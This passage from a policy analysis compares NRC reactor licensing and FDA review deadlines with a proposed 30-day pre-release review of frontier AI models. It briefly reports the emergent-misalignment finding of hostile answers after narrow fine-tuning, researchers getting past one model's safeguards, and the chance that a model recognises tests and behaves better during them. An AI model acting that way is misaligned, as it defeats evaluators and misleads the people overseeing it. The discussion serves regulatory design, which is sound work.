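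If the review time falls in proportion to the hours, the first case cuts the review from 30 days to about 16. In the earlier example of a $20 billion developer that releases four models a year, that is worth about $21 million per model. A regulator that also used pre-clearance could not simply add the two savings together, because pre-clearance would already have settled the findings about the company.

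### Where reuse breaks down

Templates work best for hazards that people already understand. The NRC wrote the Standard Review Plan for water-cooled reactors, and for Hermes 1 its staff relied largely on 1996 guidelines for research reactors, filling the gaps with guidance written for other kinds of facility. An AI template could similarly leave out a danger, and a developer that had completed every section might stop looking for dangers the template didn't cover.

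A partial remedy is to require a section on what the template does not cover. The Hermes 2 staff found the superheater problem by asking whether any new equipment could cause an accident outside the earlier analysis. Someone reviewing an AI model should ask the same about each new ability. This is harder to answer for a model, because a new ability may not be visible the way the new salt loop was on a drawing.

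A model's behaviour can also change in unintended ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original never did. A list of changes to this model would have shown only training on code. That is a strong reason to rerun all the behaviour tests after any further training, even if the developer thinks the change was narrow. Reruns can still miss a shift that none of the tests measures.

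Tests also become less useful as models improve. The hacking template dates from 2024, and its argument that a model lacks the ability to hack dangerously would no longer have worked for GPT-6 Astra by August 2026, given OpenAI's concerns about that model's hacking ability. A template's structure can outlast its tests if the regulator replaces the tests often, but the regulator would have to work much faster than the NRC, which took from 1981 to 2007 to fully update its plan.

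Secret tests stay useful for longer because developers can't train their models to pass them. But a developer can't build a standard safety case around tests it isn't allowed to see, such as the government's classified cyber tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), another problem is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests independently, though it notes that this would take extra time. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the kinds of danger tested for and the form of the safety argument, but keep the individual test questions secret.

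A mistake in a shared finding affects every approval that relies on it. If a regulator approved a hacking test that even models capable of hacking could easily fail, it could clear a dozen models because of the same error. Separate reviews might catch the mistake sooner, although reviewers with similar training could easily repeat it. The regulator should record which approvals depend on which findings, so that it can recheck all the affected models at once if a finding turns out to be wrong.

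## Deadlines, fast tracks and limited release during review

Reusing earlier findings reduces the work in a review, but an application can still be delayed while it waits. A deadline limits the time directly. Since 2024, Congress and the White House have pressed the NRC to meet fixed deadlines, some of which are not yet binding. The FDA has had deadlines for drug reviews since the 1990s, and researchers have studied whether those deadlines made its approvals less safe.

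### The NRC's new clocks

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024 as *118th Congress Public Law 67*, created an expedited procedure for some combined licences. To qualify, a reactor must have a certified design or closely resemble one the NRC has already licensed. It must also stand on or next to a site where a commercial reactor runs or used to run. From the date it accepts an application, the NRC has 18 months to finish the safety and environmental reviews, two years to finish any hearings and 25 months to make its final decision.

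These limits apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". If the NRC misses one by more than 90 days, it must give Congress an explanation and a plan for finishing the review, but the delay doesn't entitle the applicant to a licence. The procedure is ready for use, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). None of the three construction permits of 2026 went through it, because it covers only combined licences.

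In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It directs the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for a final decision on any new reactor and one year for a decision on whether an existing reactor may keep running. The NRC may pause these deadlines only for "applicant failure", and caps on its fees are supposed to enforce them.

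The NRC has carried out part of this. Its staff now aim to finish the safety evaluation of a new reactor within 18 months, and the fee caps are in place. But the NRC has left fixed deadlines for final decisions to "a future rulemaking". The caps are also weak enforcement, because an applicant whose review runs over stops paying fees but still has to wait.

The order starts the 18 months at "the first required step in the regulatory process", which could mean filing or acceptance. Long Mott, the Texas plant that got its permit in November 2026, met the limit by three days if the period began at acceptance, but missed it by about a month if it began at filing.

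On 30 October 2026 the NRC also finalised a rule on contested hearings. These hearings used to start after the staff finished their technical review. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), they now start as soon as practicable after the licensing board admits a challenge.

The rule sorts cases into three tracks. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, lists the target dates for each. A Standard case, such as a new reactor without an approved design, should end 262 days after the hearing notice. A Focused case, such as most licence renewals, should end after 217 days, and an Expedited case, such as a small increase in a plant's power, after 147 to 162. In its own announcement, the NRC puts most cases at about a year, so the target dates may leave out some steps,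 such as appeals. Once the board admits a challenge in a Standard case, it has 135 days to decide the case. This stage used to take nine months or more.

| Measure | Limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE Act expedited procedure | 25 months from acceptance to final decision | In force for some combined licences |
| NRC schedule for new reactors | 18 months from acceptance to the staff's safety evaluation | In force as a target |
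| Executive Order 14300 | 18 months to a final decision | Not yet in the NRC's regulations |
| Contested hearing rule | 147 to 262 days from the hearing notice | In force since 3 December, for new notices only |
| Narrower role for the advisory committee | None of its own | Announced as a final rule in November |
| Wider licensing overhaul | Various | Proposed in July |

The last of these is a 553-page proposal, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). The order gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations, but its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September that the work would run "well into next year".

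The shorter limit for existing reactors looks achievable. POWER Magazine reports that the NRC reviewed a licence renewal for the Robinson plant in under 12 months, its fastest review of that kind.

### What critics say the speed costs

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that Trump's nuclear orders "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must now submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this in a Reuters interview, reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). He said that the NRC still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. He can promise that because no reactor gets a licence automatically when the deadline passes. White House control over the rules is a stronger objection, because the rules determine what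 counts as safe enough.

The order also told the NRC to cut its staff, although it allowed for more people in new reactor licensing. It told the agency to shrink the independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. Under the November rule, the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A design as new as NuScale's first would presumably still go to the committee, so the rule may save little time where reviews have been longest. The risk of missing a mistake is greater for familiar designs, where the committee might have caught an error that the staff had carried over from an earlier review.

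Shorter hearings put pressure on people who challenge an application, because they may have to argue their case before the staff publish a final safety evaluation. The rule does allow a delay if the staff can't yet take a position. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm with long experience of these hearings, supported the aims but warned that the version proposed in March could be counterproductive. The NRC softened the final rule by dropping a requirement for challengers to set out more of their case at the start and adding 10 to 20 days to several deadlines.

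### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and the agency aims to act on most applications by a set date. The usual goal is now ten months for a standard drug and six for one that could be a major improvement. The FDA can also meet its goal by turning down the application for now and telling the company what is missing.

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who doubts that approval regulation suits frontier AI, studied these deadlines with Zucker and Avorn. Their paper, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.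 The withdrawal figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because withdrawals are rare.

FDA officials used the agency's records to dispute the result in the same journal. In 2012 Carpenter and three colleagues published a study in which drugs approved just before a deadline again had more safety problems. They suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

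One possible explanation is that reviewers rush to meet the deadline. Another is that they clear the easy drugs early and spend all the available time on the doubtful ones, which would be riskier under any timetable. If the second explanation is the main one, abolishing the deadline would do little good, but a short extension for hard cases might help.

Studies of review speed in general also disagree. Grabowski and Wang (2008) found no sign that faster reviews led to more serious side effects, while Olson (2008) found that they did. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. Deadlines can therefore be worthwhile overall even if Carpenter is right about the last two months.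 But the fees also paid for more reviewers, so some of the benefit came from extra staff rather than the deadlines.

The balance could be worse for an AI model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall published weights the way the FDA can get a bad drug off the market. An AI regulator should at least record which approvals came in the last days before a deadline and check whether those models caused more trouble than others. The NRC could do the same for reactors, starting with Long Mott.

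### Starting and stopping an AI clock

A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about when a 30-day review began. A fair rule would start the clock when the regulator has a complete file and working access to a nearly final model. The regulator would have a few days to reject an incomplete file, so an official couldn't stall by asking for one more document each week. The clock would stop only for the developer's failures, much as the executive order proposes for reactors.

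Suppose a developer applies on 1 June and the regulator accepts the file on 4 June. The decision is due 30 days later, on 4 July. The regulator's access to the model fails for four days, which moves the date to 8 July. The developer then replaces a safeguard, and rerunning the affected tests takes another week. The decision comes on 15 July, 44 days after the application, although the regulator has used only 30 of them. A company planning a launch should allow for the extra time, and the regulator should publish both figures.

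The NRC's hearing rule saves time by running two stages at the same time, and an AI review could similarly start during training. The regulator could inspect the developer's security, try its tests on an early version of the model and agree in advance on which results would lead to refusal. If it did 12 of the 30 days' work during training, the net delay would fall to 18 days. Results from the early version wouldn't count as proof, because later training can change a model's behaviour.

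### Sorting models by risk

The NRC already gives different kinds of application different amounts of time. Its schedules allow one month for an emergency change to a licence, six months for the smallest type of power increase and 18 months for a new reactor. An AI regulator could do something similar on a much shorter scale:

| Track | Models | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Well below every danger threshold in automated tests | 3 days |
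| Ordinary | Near a threshold, with safeguards the regulator knows | 14 days |
| Full | A new base model, a threshold crossed for the first time, or published weights | 30 days |

If ten of 20 models a year took the fast track, six the ordinary track and four the full one, the average time limit would be about 12 days. The regulator's workload would fall by about 60%, assuming the same number of testers on each track. Much of this saving overlaps with the saving from developer pre-clearance, so a regulator that used both couldn't simply add the two together.

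Test results should determine a model's review track, since its name and price are poor guides to what it can do. A bad result during review should also move the model to a slower track. Otherwise developers would have a strong incentive to get a risky model classified as a minor update.

### Limited release to trusted users

A regulator can reduce the losses from delay by letting some customers use the model during review. Sexton proposes starting with the defenders of critical infrastructure.

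Early access also helps the developer. In the earlier example of a company with $20 billion in revenue, a month's delay cost about $180 million. If trusted users would bring in a fifth of the new model's profit, giving them access from the first day would cut the cost to about $144 million.

The developer would have to keep the model on its own servers, record how people use it and be able to cut off access within minutes. Access could widen in steps, perhaps to security teams in the first week and to other vetted companies in the third, if no serious problems appeared.

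These users would find some problems that testers miss, such as safeguards that block legitimate work. But vetted companies behave much better than the public, so a month without misuse at 20 banks gives the regulator almost no evidence of what criminals would try. Even a small release carries some risk, because customers' accounts can be stolen.

Choosing the users is also awkward. During the GPT-5.6 preview, the government approved each company individually, which invites favouritism and gives the approved companies a head start on their competitors. A better rule would require published criteria and open access to any organisation that meets them. It would also cap the length of the limited release, which Executive Order 14409 doesn't do.

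### When time runs out

A deadline has little effect unless the law specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. The law could let the developer release the model unless the government has blocked it, or it could keep the model off the market until the government approves it, as with reactors.

The FDA has tried both release by default and mandatory approval. From 1938 to 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide, repeatedly found the application inadequate, which kept the drug off the American market until evidence of birth defects arrived from Europe. In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. But a company can still begin human trials 30 days after notifying the FDA, unless the agency objects. Release by default seems more acceptable for trials because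 they expose relatively few people.

Anthropic's draft bill is close to the 1938 rule but makes it harder for the government to object. According to Stanciuc's report on the leaked text, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A regulator that hadn't finished its tests would have little evidence to present. Even finished tests might not be enough, since they can show that a model could help with an attack without showing that anyone is about to attempt one. The draft would protect developers well against arbitrary orders like the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June.

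Senate negotiators are considering a draft bill with a stronger power, which would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The developer could then challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. In mid-September the negotiators, who include Senate majority leader John Thune, had not published a text. They were still discussing how much power the government should have and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

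Both drafts seem to allow release unless the government acts, so they differ mainly in who has to go to court. This could matter more than the length of the review. If a case takes three months, it could leave a dangerous model on sale for that time under Anthropic's version, or keep a harmless one off the market under the Senate's.

A simple calculation helps in choosing the default. Blocking an unfinished case for another month is worthwhile if:

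reduction in the chance of disaster × cost of the disaster > cost of a month's delay

Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and the delay costs the developer $180 million. Blocking release is then worthwhile if the extra month of review would lower the chance of disaster by more than 0.18 percentage points. If customers lose another $360 million by waiting, the required reduction rises to 0.54 points. Most cheaper models probably pose less risk than that, but a model that has just crossed a threshold for hacking or biological weapons could easily pose more.

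The default could therefore depend on the track. A model on the fast or ordinary track could go on sale if the regulator had not decided by the deadline. A model on the full track could stay in limited release for one extension of, say, 14 days, if the regulator published its reasons. After that the regulator would have to approve or refuse it, and the developer could appeal to a court that also had a short deadline. The extension would also reduce the pressure that Carpenter blames for bad last-minute decisions.

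### Testers and budgets

A regulator can meet a deadline only if it has enough people. The number it needs on average is:

testers employed = releases a year × (weeks per review ÷ 52) × testers per review

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released about 20 main models a year between August 2025 and November 2026. Counting more developers and cheaper models might raise that to 40. Each tester costs about $500,000 a year at the NRC's hourly rate, including overhead.

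| Releases a year | Weeks per review | Testers per review | Testers employed | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3 | 10 | 17 | $8m |
| 20 | 4.3 | 30 | 50 | $25m |
| 40 | 4.3 | 30 | 99 | $50m |
| 40 | 13 | 30 | 300 | $150m |

CAISI's $15 million budget would cover only the first row, and it also has to fund the centre's other work. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, which would cover any of the first three rows. He notes that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called for the same amount. So did the original draft of the Great American AI Act, a separate proposal from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors.

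A regulator staffed for the average workload would have had to rush reviews or miss deadlines in the busiest weeks. If every model had spent the 30 days before its release under review, four reviews would have been open at once in late October 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4. With 30 testers on each, the regulator would have needed 120 people, more than twice the average of 50. The $100 million budget could pay for 120 testers and leave $40 million for everything else.

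Some of that would go on computing. OpenAI used over 700,000 chip-hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the same effort would cost a regulator about $1 million per model. Testing 20 models would cost about $21 million, more than CAISI's budget. The regulator could charge developers for this, as the NRC charges for its reviewers' time. Salaries might also be higher than the NRC's, because the regulator would compete with AI companies for staff.

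### AI tools for reviewers

Executive Order 14300 makes it US policy to use new technology to speed up the testing and approval of reactor designs. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a project to use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that go into nuclear licence applications. Such tools should save applicants time on paperwork. They would have helped less with NuScale's first review, because the design was unfinished.

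The possible saving depends on how much of a review the tools can do. If they do a share s of the work k times faster, a review that used to take L days now takes:

L × (1 − s + s/k)

If AI does half the work of a 30-day review ten times faster than people would, the review takes 16.5 days. Making the AI a thousand times faster than people instead of ten saves only about another day and a half, because people still do the other half at the old speed.

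For AI models, a smaller share of the work may be left to automate, because machines already run many of the tests. When OpenAI strengthened GPT-5.6's safeguards, fixing the problems that automated attacks found probably took longer than finding them. AI can help with the fixes too, but the developer is responsible for those, so this doesn't shorten the regulator's work.

AI tools could help most with reading. They could compare a new safety case with the last one, find claims without evidence and search thousands of test transcripts for odd behaviour. A regulator would have to check the results, since a tool built on one company's model might miss the same problems as that model or rate it too favourably. The regulator could run tools from several developers and have people recheck a random sample. Applicants can also use AI to produce far more text, and reviewing it could take up some of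 the time saved.

### What a 30-day review could establish

Thirty days is long enough to run established tests of a model's hacking ability and biological knowledge, giving it good tools and many attempts. Skilled testers could attack the safeguards for several weeks. The regulator could also inspect the developer's security and confirm that the model it tested is the one going on sale. These checks should catch a model that clearly crosses a known threshold, or safeguards that fail against known attacks.

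Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 30,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be almost one in 10,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could then have up to 10,000 failures a day.

Limited release would add evidence. If 20 companies each had 200 people using the model for ten conversations a day over 20 working days, that would produce 800,000 conversations. If somebody checked them all and found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about one in 270,000, but only for users like these. Neither figure applies to determined attackers, who look for a prompt that works. Amazon's researchers, for example, got around Fable 5's safeguards despite the testing before its release.

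Other questions take longer than a month to answer. Researchers testing whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work have to recruit people, train them and watch them for weeks or months. An AI agent that works on one project for several weeks could complete only a run or two during the review. The regulator also couldn't see how people come to depend on a model, or what others will build with it. It might also miss a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them.

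The regulator could approve the model for six months and require the developer to carry out the longer studies in that time. The FDA's accelerated approval program similarly lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it runs further trials. Some companies were slow to finish those trials, and in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a trial be under way before it approves the drug. An AI regulator could likewise require the developer to start the longer studies by day 30.
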